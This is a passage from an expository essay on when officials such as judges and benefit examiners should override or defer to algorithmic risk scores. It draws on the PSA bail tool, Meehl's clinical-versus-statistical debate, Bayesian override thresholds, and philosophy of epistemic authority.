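# Human Oversight of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decisions: When Discretion Improves on Deference

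## What officials do when an algorithm advises them

Courts, benefit agencies, child-protection offices and health insurers use algorithms to advise on decisions about individual people. Usually a judge, caseworker or claims examiner receives the algorithm's output, may look at other material, and then makes the final decision. This practice is commonly called human oversight, which Green (2022) defines in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. The definition covers a judge considering whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial, but not a public task force reviewing the same software.

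The adjudicator, or official, is the person with legal authority to decide the case. Officials defer when they follow the algorithm's recommendation without substituting their own judgement. Discretion is the authority to depart from the recommendation, and an override is a decision that does so. The practical question is when officials should override and when they should defer.

### From criminal record to bail decision

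In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing after an arrest chooses mainly between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires the arrested person to deposit a set sum with the court to be released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial there in which the judge received an algorithm's output in only some cases. The judge's choice of bond does not by itself determine who stays in jail, because some people pay their cash bail and leave, while the jail holds some people with signature bonds at the request of immigration or other authorities.

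The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that now supports the tool, its developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the records were incomplete or the person had been detained. A person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody finds out what that person would have done if free. Outcomes are visible only for some decisions, a recurring difficulty in this field that researchers call the selective labels problem.

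The PSA uses nine facts about each arrested person: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. It does not use race or gender. Each fact carries points based on how strongly it is associated with a particular outcome (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2016). The points are added into raw scores for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. A pending charge counts towards all three scores, but a prior sentence to incarceration counts towards only one (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2020). The PSA converts the first two raw scores to scales from one to six and the third to a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each of these is a risk score, an estimate of how likely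 an outcome is given the data entered.

A risk score alone does not recommend an action. In Dane County, a second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either "cash bail" or "signature bond". Turning a probability into an action requires a decision threshold, the probability at which the preferred action changes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) observe in *Man and Machine* that no dataset can determine whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk. A lower threshold catches more people who would reoffend but also burdens more people who would not. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, and in Dane County that judgement is built into the formula before the judge enters the courtroom.

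The local table that links scores to release conditions can reflect a contestable policy choice. *PSA Requirements* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, advises that this table should never include detention or financial conditions. Dane County's formula recommends cash bail for some people, which conflicts with the programme's later guidance, although the scores it uses come from the same nine facts.

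The judge then decides. A guide for another court, Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, lists what a judge weighs besides the scores: the arguments of the prosecutor and defence counsel, and the person's circumstances. Private evidence is information about a case that the official has and the algorithm does not, even if everyone in the courtroom has heard it.

Judges do use their discretion. The Dane County judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge had not received the PSA, and in 24.5% of the 948 cases where the judge had. Receiving the PSA therefore reduced disagreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but most of it remained. In most of the overrides (162 of 232), the judge ordered a signature bond where the formula recommended cash bail. These counts don't show whether the judge or the formula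 was right.

### Official alone, official with algorithm, algorithm alone

Whether discretion helps depends on what it is compared with. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish decisions made by a human alone, by a human with the algorithm's advice, and by the algorithm alone. Their trial in Dane County included only the first two. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so its performance has to be inferred, and selective labels make that hard.

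An agency deciding whether to buy an algorithm needs to know whether officials make better decisions with its advice than without it, while an agency deciding whether to take discretion away needs to know whether advised officials do better than the algorithm alone. Results on one comparison do not carry over to the other because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in their review of the research on courts, a tool may predict well without outperforming judges, and may outperform judges in a head-to-head test without improving their decisions when they receive it as advice. Even an accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it. The review finds that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

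Adding a human reviewer to an algorithm does not necessarily improve decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper argues that a pessimistic reading of this result neglects what people can learn. That objection concerns what combinations could achieve with better conditions for learning, so the average result is still a reason for caution.

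The algorithms' predictions are also far from perfect. For a tool that predicts reoffending, a common measure of predictive quality, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend above a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

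### What "correct" means for different algorithms

The PSA predicts what will happen after the hearing, so later events can be used to check its scores, but only across many cases. If a person with a predicted risk of 20% is rearrested, the score may still have been sound, because about one in five such people are expected to be rearrested. The appropriate check is calibration, which compares the predicted risk for a group with the share of that group who go on to have the outcome. Few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

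Other algorithms imitate past decisions. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten years of rulings by a disability appeals board to predict how the board would rule on a new claim. The model is counted as accurate when its prediction matches the board's ruling. If the board wrongly refused one class of claimant throughout those years, a perfectly accurate model will predict refusals for them too. An official who overrides the model in such a case applies the law correctly, even though the override lowers measured accuracy.

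Still other algorithms apply a legal rule and make no forecast. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit, where eligibility depends on fixed thresholds for income and expenses. The program is correct when the facts entered are true and the code matches the statute. Officials are useful here for catching errors, such as wages entered twice or an exemption the programmer misread, which takes no special feel for human behaviour.

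Public agencies use algorithms for different kinds of tasks, sometimes in the same office. Green mentions welfare agencies that use them to determine eligibility for benefits and child-protection workers who use predictive models to choose which families to investigate. Researchers have concentrated on prediction in criminal justice, largely because rearrests and missed court dates give them a fairly clear benchmark. Their findings apply much less to an official checking benefit calculations.

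### Clinical and statistical prediction

Researchers have been comparing experts with formulas for about a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which released prisoners would offend again. As Recht recounts, Burgess chose 21 factors, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

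Burgess also compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Among the men they thought unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the formula was right 86% of the time. Among those they thought likely to violate it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the formula 51%. Unlike the formula, the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain".

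In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how such comparisons turn out in general. In this literature, clinical prediction means any judgement that combines information informally, while statistical prediction combines it with a formula based on past rates. Meehl compared the two only on questions with a few possible answers, and required that both use the same information. The book discussed about a dozen studies besides Burgess's, and Meehl collected more for decades afterwards. Recht reports that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians in these comparisons and often much better.

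Many clinicians objected to statistical prediction because each person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that any particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine by saying that if patients were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be worthless too. Meehl was closer to Hill, but he partly conceded Allport's point with a now-standard example. Suppose a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero.

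Meehl did not think this entitled clinicians to depart from the table whenever a case felt unusual. He argued that if a clinician claims to recognise special cases, one should record how often those claims turn out right, and ignore them if the record is worse than the table's. This is why the book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word."

Recht shows that the formula's advantage follows almost by definition from the terms of the contest. Sort people into groups with identical recorded data $x$, and let $q_x$ be the share of a group to whom the outcome happens. If everyone in the group must get the same prediction $p$, the group's average score is

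$$q_x S(p,1) + (1-q_x)S(p,0),$$

where $S$ is whatever scoring rule the parties agreed on beforehand. Nothing about any individual is left in the expression, so the best prediction depends only on $q_x$. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the best $p$ is exactly $q_x$.

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 30 of them will be rearrested. A formula that assigns each of them a 30% risk gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An official senses differences among them and assigns 10% to one half and 50% to the other. If these impressions are unrelated to what happens, so that 30% of each half are rearrested, the score worsens to 0.25. If the true rates in the two halves are 10% and 50%, the score improves to 0.17. The official makes the same predictions in both cases, and they help only when they reflect real differences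 that the records don't show. Recht's proof doesn't rule out this kind of improvement, which the broken leg illustrates, because the proof holds only for people who have nothing but $x$ to go on.

The proof also assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk assessments stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

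Later meta-analyses mostly confirmed Meehl. By Recht's account, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the formula and the clinicians were close in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis, led by Aegisdottir (2006), covered 48 predictions. The statistical method did better in 52% of them, the two performed comparably in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

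For criminal risk in particular, this evidence was weaker than commonly believed. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious limitations that created a high risk of bias. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for experts' predictions. Such decisions are a poor substitute because a parole board, for example, may refuse release for reasons unrelated to expected reoffending.

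The same group, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), then did the missing review. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did, and the advantage remained after adjustment for risk of bias. The review supports Meehl's conclusion with much stronger evidence for offending. However, it compares tools with unaided judgement. An official who sees the score and departs from it in one case out of four is doing a different task, and may do better or worse than either the tool or unaided judgement.

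### Two expectations about discretion

Green describes judges, caseworkers and other front-line officials as caught between treating everyone alike and responding to the particular person, and sees human oversight as an attempt to combine an algorithm's consistency with human flexibility. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what officials add when they depart from the algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang write in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that overrides in bail decisions may contribute valuable private information, or may reintroduce the human biases and mistakes that the algorithm was meant to remove.

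Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express both possibilities in notation. The algorithm's prediction is a function of recorded data, $f(X)$. The judge's prediction is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for relevant facts missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ stands for noise, such as the judge's own fatigue or a defendant's demeanour that has little to do with risk. A judge cannot simply use $U$ and ignore $\varepsilon$, because both are present in the same hearing and a misleading impression can feel just like an insight.

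Which expectation comes true in a given office depends on whether officials have evidence that the algorithm lacks and the skill to use it without giving weight to noise. It also depends on whether the law allows the decision to serve an omitted goal, meaning one that the algorithm was not built to predict or weigh. None of this matters unless officials have some reason to spend effort on verification, which means checking whether a recommendation is right before they adopt it.

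## When an official who wants the right answer should depart

Suppose an official cares only about reaching the right answer, has no goal that the algorithm leaves out, such as keeping a family together, and does not worry about who gets the blame if an override goes badly. Probability theory then gives a fairly exact rule for when to depart from a recommendation. The rule is simple but easy to misapply, because it depends on how much of the official's evidence the score already reflects.

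### The rule for a single case

Take a simplified bail decision in which the judge can only release or detain, and let $p$ be the probability that the person will reoffend if free. Releasing someone who reoffends is a false negative, with cost $c_{FN}$. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended is a false positive, with cost $c_{FP}$. Release therefore has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, and detention an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set the two equal to find the decision threshold:

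$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Detention is the better choice above $p^*$ and release is better below it. If a missed offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed offence is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

The risk score supplies a starting value for $p$, and private evidence then moves it. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that 30% becomes 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule,

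$$\text{new odds} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{reoffends},\, x)}{P(E \mid \text{does not reoffend},\, x)},$$

where $E$ is the private evidence and $x$ is the data behind the score. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more common such evidence is among people who reoffend than among people who don't, counting only people with the same recorded data.

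Say the score is 30% and the threshold is 50%, so the algorithm recommends release. At the hearing, the prosecutor plays a voicemail in which the defendant threatens a witness after the arrest. If such messages are three times as common among people who go on to reoffend as among those who don't, the odds become 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of 56%. The judge should override the recommendation and detain the defendant. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) contrasts people, who can ask questions that fit the individual, with algorithms, which use the same inputs for everyone. Hearings can bring out facts like the voicemail because people can ask such questions.

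The same voicemail would not justify departing from every score. With a 50% threshold, an official needs evidence with a likelihood ratio just over 1.2 to depart from a score of 45%, above 2.3 for a score of 30%, and above 9 for a score of 10%. Evidence in the defendant's favour has a ratio below 1 and can bring a high score below the threshold.

Even a correct override will often turn out badly. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release 100 people who each have a 56% risk of reoffending, the judge will detain 44 who would not have reoffended. Following the recommendation would have led to 56 errors instead. An agency can therefore learn very little from a single bad outcome about whether the judge was right to override.

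Some officials see a recommendation without the score behind it, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's main model. Their starting estimate is then the average risk among people who get that recommendation. If that average is 20% for people recommended for release, the voicemail raises the judge's estimate to only 43%. The judge defers, although the score and the voicemail together would have justified detention.

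McLaughlin and Spiess focus mainly on officials who face a personal penalty for disagreeing with advice. For example, a judge might suffer an extra loss $\Delta$ whenever someone they released against advice reoffends. The judge's risk threshold for release then drops to $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN}+\Delta)$. If $c_{FP}$, $c_{FN}$ and $\Delta$ are equal, the threshold drops from 50% to 33%, so the judge detains people with a 40% risk of reoffending despite believing that release would be better.

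### Evidence the score already contains

Suppose that instead of playing a voicemail, the prosecutor gives a long and vivid account of the defendant's earlier convictions and missed court dates. Such a history may well be three times as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't. But the algorithm already used those convictions and missed dates to arrive at 30%, and everyone with the same recorded data has much the same history. Within that group, the account helps only if it adds something to the record, perhaps the reason for one missed date. If the account is 1.3 times as likely for those in the group who reoffend as for those who don't, the odds of reoffending are 3/7 × 1.3, or about 0.56. This is a probability of 36%, so the judge should defer.

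A judge who multiplies by 3 here counts the convictions twice. Even an unbiased judge can make this logical error. The judge has used the frequency of such a history among all reoffenders, but the rule requires its frequency among reoffenders with the same data.

A medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much can depend on this. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the system err independently. But if the doctor's flag only repeats what the system found in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. The doctor and the system agree in both situations, so the doctor can't tell from agreement alone which figure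 is right.

Amin and colleagues go on to model a person who ignores such overlap. The person and the AI each draw on a common pool of clues about some unknown quantity, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who knows the overlap and allows for it never does worse by adding the AI's estimate to their own. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating the two as independent, and someone who makes it has an expected squared error of

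$$\frac{T+2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

where $T$ is the sum of three precisions: that of background knowledge ($\tau_0$), that of the person's own evidence ($\tau_H$) and that of the AI's estimate ($\tau_A$). With no overlap the error would be just $1/T$, so the part containing $\lambda$ is the price of overlap. When $\lambda$ is below one half, the AI's estimate helps even this person. When it is above one half, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI.

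When $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the AI starts to help once its precision passes about 0.68. Beyond about 1.10, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using it. The person using the AI is more accurate than either alone only between those values, and never when the overlap is above 0.75.

The direction of this result is more useful than the exact values, which come from a model with normally distributed noise. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in practice to future work. As long as developers improve an algorithm by extracting more from the same kinds of records, the overlap stays roughly constant while precision rises, so an official who keeps double counting will eventually do worse than the algorithm alone. In the same model, an official who allows for overlap always adds something. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*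 (2026) finds a related divide when an algorithm selects which facts to show a person. Extra private information can only reduce the expected error of someone who updates by Bayes' rule, so a designer who assumes the user has none is preparing for the worst case. That guarantee does not extend to users whom the paper classes as naive.

### From one case to a policy

An agency can't observe a judge's likelihood ratios, but it can count overrides and try to find out how many were right. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the algorithm corrects an error if it was wrong and creates one if it was right. Let $h$ be the share of overridden cases in which the algorithm was wrong. Then $n$ overrides remove $hn$ errors and add $(1-h)n$. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides help only when $h$ is more than one half.

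Suppose an algorithm makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and officials override 60 of its recommendations. If 36 of the overrides are right, they remove 36 errors and add 24, which leaves 88. If only 24 are right, 112 errors remain. Officials who picked their 60 cases at random would be right about 6 times, which would leave about 148 errors.

Being right more than half the time may sound like a low bar. But this algorithm is wrong in only one case out of ten, so the officials have to find a set of cases in which it errs at more than five times its average rate. The bar rises quickly with accuracy:

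| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Break-even error rate among overridden cases, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 200 | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 100 | 5 times |
| 98% | 20 | 25 times |

A simple algorithm can be highly accurate. If only 10% of defendants would reoffend, a program that recommends release for everyone is right 90% of the time. As with any algorithm that is 90% accurate, overriding it improves accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which is five times its overall error rate.

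Errors also tend to cluster near the threshold. When the score is 48%, the recommendation is wrong almost half the time, so weak evidence can justify an override. The gain is small, though. If the evidence raises the risk to 52%, overriding in 100 such cases avoids about four errors.

Overrides can pass the break-even test as a group even when many of them do harm. For example, the officials might have felt sure about 40 of their 60 overrides and been right in 30 of those, but had doubts about the other 20 and been right in only 6. They would still have been right in 36 overrides, leaving 88 errors. If they had overridden only the 40 cases they felt sure about, 80 errors would remain.

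When the two kinds of error have different costs, let $G$ be the gain from correcting a decision and $L$ the loss from spoiling one. Overrides pay when $hG$ exceeds $(1-h)L$, or

$$h > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In bail cases, the share of overrides that must be right depends on their direction. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain gains $c_{FP}$ if the algorithm was wrong and loses $c_{FN}$ if it was right. If a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, more than 75% of these overrides must be right, compared with more than 25% of overrides towards detention. A single success rate for all overrides can therefore mislead. In Dane County, 162 of the judge's 232 overrides made after seeing the algorithm's output were towards leniency. Most of the overrides would therefore need to meet the higher threshold if the county considered missed offences the worse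 error, or the lower one if it considered needless detentions worse.

Review itself costs something too. If officials examine $N$ cases at a cost of $k$ each in order to make $n$ overrides, the whole exercise is worthwhile only when

$$n\,[hG-(1-h)L] > Nk.$$

In the example with 36 correct overrides, review prevents a net 12 errors. At half an hour per case, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about 42 hours for each error avoided. That may be a reasonable use of time when the error is a needless month in jail, but probably not when it is a small overpayment.

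### When the score or the evidence is doubtful

The calculations so far assume that the score is calibrated. If only 15% of people with a score of 30% reoffend, evidence with a ratio of 3 gives a risk of 35%, and the judge should not detain. If 45% of them reoffend, the same evidence gives 71%. Since few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, a judge may have no way of knowing whether the true rate is closer to 15% or 45%. An agency that does know should correct the score for everyone, since judges who adjust it individually will adjust it differently.

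A case can also be unlike those in the training data, as when a court applies a tool for adults to a 17-year-old. The judge can reasonably doubt the score then, but the doubt doesn't automatically justify an override. Suppose the judge sees an even chance that the score means nothing for 17-year-olds. If it does mean nothing, the best estimate is the local average, say 16%. The starting value is then 23%, halfway between 16% and 30%. The threatening voicemail now raises it to 47%, so the judge should follow the recommendation to release despite trusting the algorithm less than before.

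Officials can be just as unsure about their own evidence. A judge may find a defendant's manner threatening without knowing whether that impression means anything. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that such impressions are informative, arising with 60% of people who will reoffend and 20% of people who won't, or that they are noise, arising with 40% of both groups. The judge should average the rates within each group before taking the ratio, (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.4), which gives about 1.7 instead of the 3 that an informative impression would give. The risk rises from 30% to 42%, and the judge should defer.

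Past decisions can help show whether such impressions are informative. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether people's predictions still carry information about outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. If they do, the people may know something that isn't in the data. But the test requires outcomes, so in bail it is subject to the selective labels problem. It also can't show whether a judge's impression in today's case is one of the informative ones.

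High confidence is a less reliable guide to when to override an algorithm than it seems, even when the official is well calibrated. Suppose an official is 95% sure in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950. If the algorithm recommends the opposite in 60 cases, and these include 40 of the official's 50 errors, the official is right in only 20 of the 60 cases where an override is possible.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed procedures that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or siding with the most confident party. They prove that unless such a procedure practically always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the least accurate party in some situations. The one exception is certainty, because a calibrated official who is 100% sure is right whatever the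 algorithm recommends. This suggests an arrangement where one party decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. Meehl's broken leg comes close to this.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible situation, so it does not imply that combining judgements usually fails. Peng and colleagues note that combining them can work when the parties err independently, or when someone has learned from past cases how each performs when they disagree. An official who knows which facts produced the score also has more information than the two probabilities alone.

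When an official and an algorithm reach different answers from exactly the same information, the official has no private evidence, and the disagreement shows only that one of them has weighed the evidence badly. Philosophers discuss such disagreements between equally reliable people. On the equal weight view, a judge who estimates 60% against an algorithm's 30% should move to 45%, while on the total evidence view the original evidence continues to count as well. Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, rejects both in favour of a view on which the disagreement pre-empts some of a person's reasons. But officials and algorithms are seldom equally reliable when they work from the same records, and formulas have matched or beaten experts in most comparisons. The official should usually defer unless they have private evidence of a specific fault, such as knowing that a clerk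 entered a conviction twice.

### Treating an algorithm as an authority

An epistemic authority is someone better placed than you to find the truth about a subject. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold the pre-emption view, which says that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons for or against a belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether this view also applies to "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems reliable enough to play this role.

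The usual argument for pre-emption is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks lowering your accuracy. A judge who is right 75% of the time makes 250 errors in 1,000 cases, while an algorithm with 90% accuracy makes 100. Even if they never err in the same case, they disagree in 350 cases and the judge is right in 100 of them, or 29%. If they sometimes err in the same case, the judge is right in an even smaller share of their disagreements. A judge who overrides the algorithm whenever they disagree will therefore make decisions less accurate. But a judge could still improve on the algorithm by overriding it in only a few of the 350 cases and being right in most of those, which private evidence might allow.

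Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a stronger argument, based on double counting. An expert has normally considered everything a layperson knows about the question, and weighed it more skilfully. A layperson who adds the same reasons to the expert's verdict will reach a different answer, most likely a worse one. Grundmann compares this to learning that some red-looking objects are under a red lamp. Their red appearance then stops being evidence that they are red, however vivid it is. In the same way, a vivid account of convictions already included in the score should not move the judge at all.

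Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think they hold evidence that the expert lacks. The expert must also be judging within their own field, and the evidence must permit no more than one reasonable answer. Grundmann thinks laypeople who consult experts usually meet these conditions. A judge looking at a score computed from nine facts often fails the first one. For that judge, pre-emption and Bayes' rule give much the same result, because under both the judge gives no further weight to evidence already in the score and gives new evidence the weight it deserves.

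Critics often raise the case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's word replaces the patient's own medical reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing. Grundmann replies that the doctor's word replaces only reasons within the doctor's field, so the patient can still point to what other doctors think. Grundmann also notes that some expert claims sound absurd but are true, such as Einstein's claims about simultaneity.

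The equivalent for a judge might be a risk score of 95% for someone with no record. On Grundmann's view, the absurdity of the score is not in itself a reason to reject it, so the judge needs some independent sign of error. This seems too strict for software, because an agency can find out how often its data are wrong. If 1% of files contain serious entry errors, and such a score appears in 5% of those files but only 0.05% of sound ones, then a file with that score has about a 50% chance of containing a serious error. The judge should check the file before relying on the score.

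Lange argues that the classic objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has considered everything, including facts it had no access to. The system shows no hesitation or reasoning that might alert them to a failure. And an opaque system gives no reasons for its output, so a user who sets their own reasons aside has none left. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, raises a problem that arises even when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Under pre-emption, a benefits examiner who correctly sees that a claimant earns too much would have to base that belief on the program's output alone. Grundmann can reply that the examiner still has the pre-empted reasons and they merely stop counting, but that doesn't help an examiner whose only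 reason was ever the output.

Lange proposes that an output should count as one reason among others, rather than pre-empt the user's own reasons. Users should defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances: the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition is a good reason to stop and think, but it is not enough to justify an override. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, for example, can be new to the system and still leave its recommendation correct. Lange also suggests giving the system the new information and asking for an updated assessment, which would avoid double counting if the system can accept that information.

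Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can be an authority at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the abilities that real expertise requires, so accuracy alone creates no obligation to rely on them. But they hold that a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a different critic of the analogy with experts, arguing that AI need not be an expert to be a source of authority. For an official who only wants the right answer, the break-even condition is the same whether the algorithm is an expert or an instrument.

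How the official comes to trust the algorithm matters. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to pick out an authority and then believing it on its authority. Algorithms ease this tension somewhat, because an agency can measure their accuracy on past cases without settling the case at hand. The official also needs a list of the algorithm's inputs. Without one, the official cannot tell whether a troubling fact is new or already part of the score, and so cannot usefully apply either Bayes' rule or Grundmann's version of pre-emption.

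## Evidence the official has and the algorithm lacks

An official can tell from a list of the algorithm's inputs which facts it lacks, but not why it lacks them. The reason usually determines whether an agency should add such facts to the algorithm or leave them to the official. A fact may be missing because nobody recorded it, the developer chose not to use it, it first came up at the hearing, or it happened after the agency collected its data. The algorithm may also have a wrong value in place of the fact.

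### Why the fact is missing

Officials sometimes know relevant facts that are not in the algorithm's data. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), a study of advising at Georgia State University, describes a student who could not walk long distances because of a medical condition. The adviser helped the student plan a timetable with classrooms close together. The university could add a question about walking to its enrolment form, but thousands of students would have to answer it for the sake of a few, and it could add endless similar questions. A developer also needs many past cases with the same fact to estimate how much weight it deserves. It therefore makes sense to leave rare facts to the official. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, such as trouble paying fees, the agency does better to record it for everyone, so that the algorithm can weigh it the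 same way each time.

Other facts are on file, but the algorithm doesn't use them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a child-protection tool in Colorado that doesn't use the allegation in the current report, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers where the tool runs. An agency should usually add such facts to the algorithm if it can, since formulas tend to combine recorded facts at least as well as people do. But developers leave some facts out on purpose. The Colorado tool excludes race, ethnicity and disability, and a caseworker who adjusts the score for a family's race undoes that choice.

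A new fact raised at a hearing may change an input the tool already uses. If defence counsel shows that a pending charge was dropped that morning, a clerk can correct the entry and run the score again, which is better than having the judge guess how much the charge contributed. But if a relative offers the defendant a place to live, and the tool has no input for housing offers, only the judge can take the offer into account before the decision is due.

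The algorithm's data can also be out of date. A claimant may lose a job a week after the benefit agency checked payroll records. In child-protection cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the adults sometimes change roles as the case develops, such as when a different person is identified as the perpetrator (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). More frequent updates solve most of this problem, and officials can account for changes that happen between updates.

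When an official sees that an input is wrong, the best response is to correct it and recompute the score. An override helps only one person and leaves the error in place for the next official who opens the file. Fixing the cause of the error also helps people whose officials did not notice it.

### What is it worth to choose the questions?

This leaves the official mainly with facts too unusual to have their own data field. Iakovlev and Liang model how much such facts are worth on average. In their model, a person has $n$ yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function $f$ turns them into the quantity of interest $y$, such as how ill the person is. Every evaluator sees a few standard characteristics, such as symptoms and test results. The rest are nonstandard, such as religious practices or data from a fitness tracker.

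The algorithm uses the same subset of the nonstandard characteristics for everyone. The human has time for fewer, but can look at different ones for each person. Each then makes the best possible estimate, which is the average of $f$ over all profiles that match the characteristics observed.

Instead of modelling the conversation, Iakovlev and Liang assume that it goes as well as it possibly could, so that the human sees exactly the characteristics that serve the person best. They define the value of context as the gain from this ideal conversation:

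$$v = \max_{|H|\le \alpha_h n} U(H) - U(\varnothing),$$

where $H$ is the set of nonstandard characteristics the human sees, $\alpha_h$ is the share there is time for, and $U$ is the person's payoff from the resulting evaluation. $U(\varnothing)$ is the payoff when the human sees only the standard characteristics.

For some functions, the value of context is large. Suppose $y$ is $c$ when two characteristics match and $-c$ when they differ. An evaluator who sees only one of them has to estimate zero, while one who sees both knows $y$. But the person usually doesn't know which function applies, so the model averages over the possibilities under two assumptions. Exchangeability means that nobody knows in advance which nonstandard characteristics matter, or whether a yes is better than a no. Constant unpredictability means that adding characteristics describes a person in more detail without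 making $y$ easier to predict overall.

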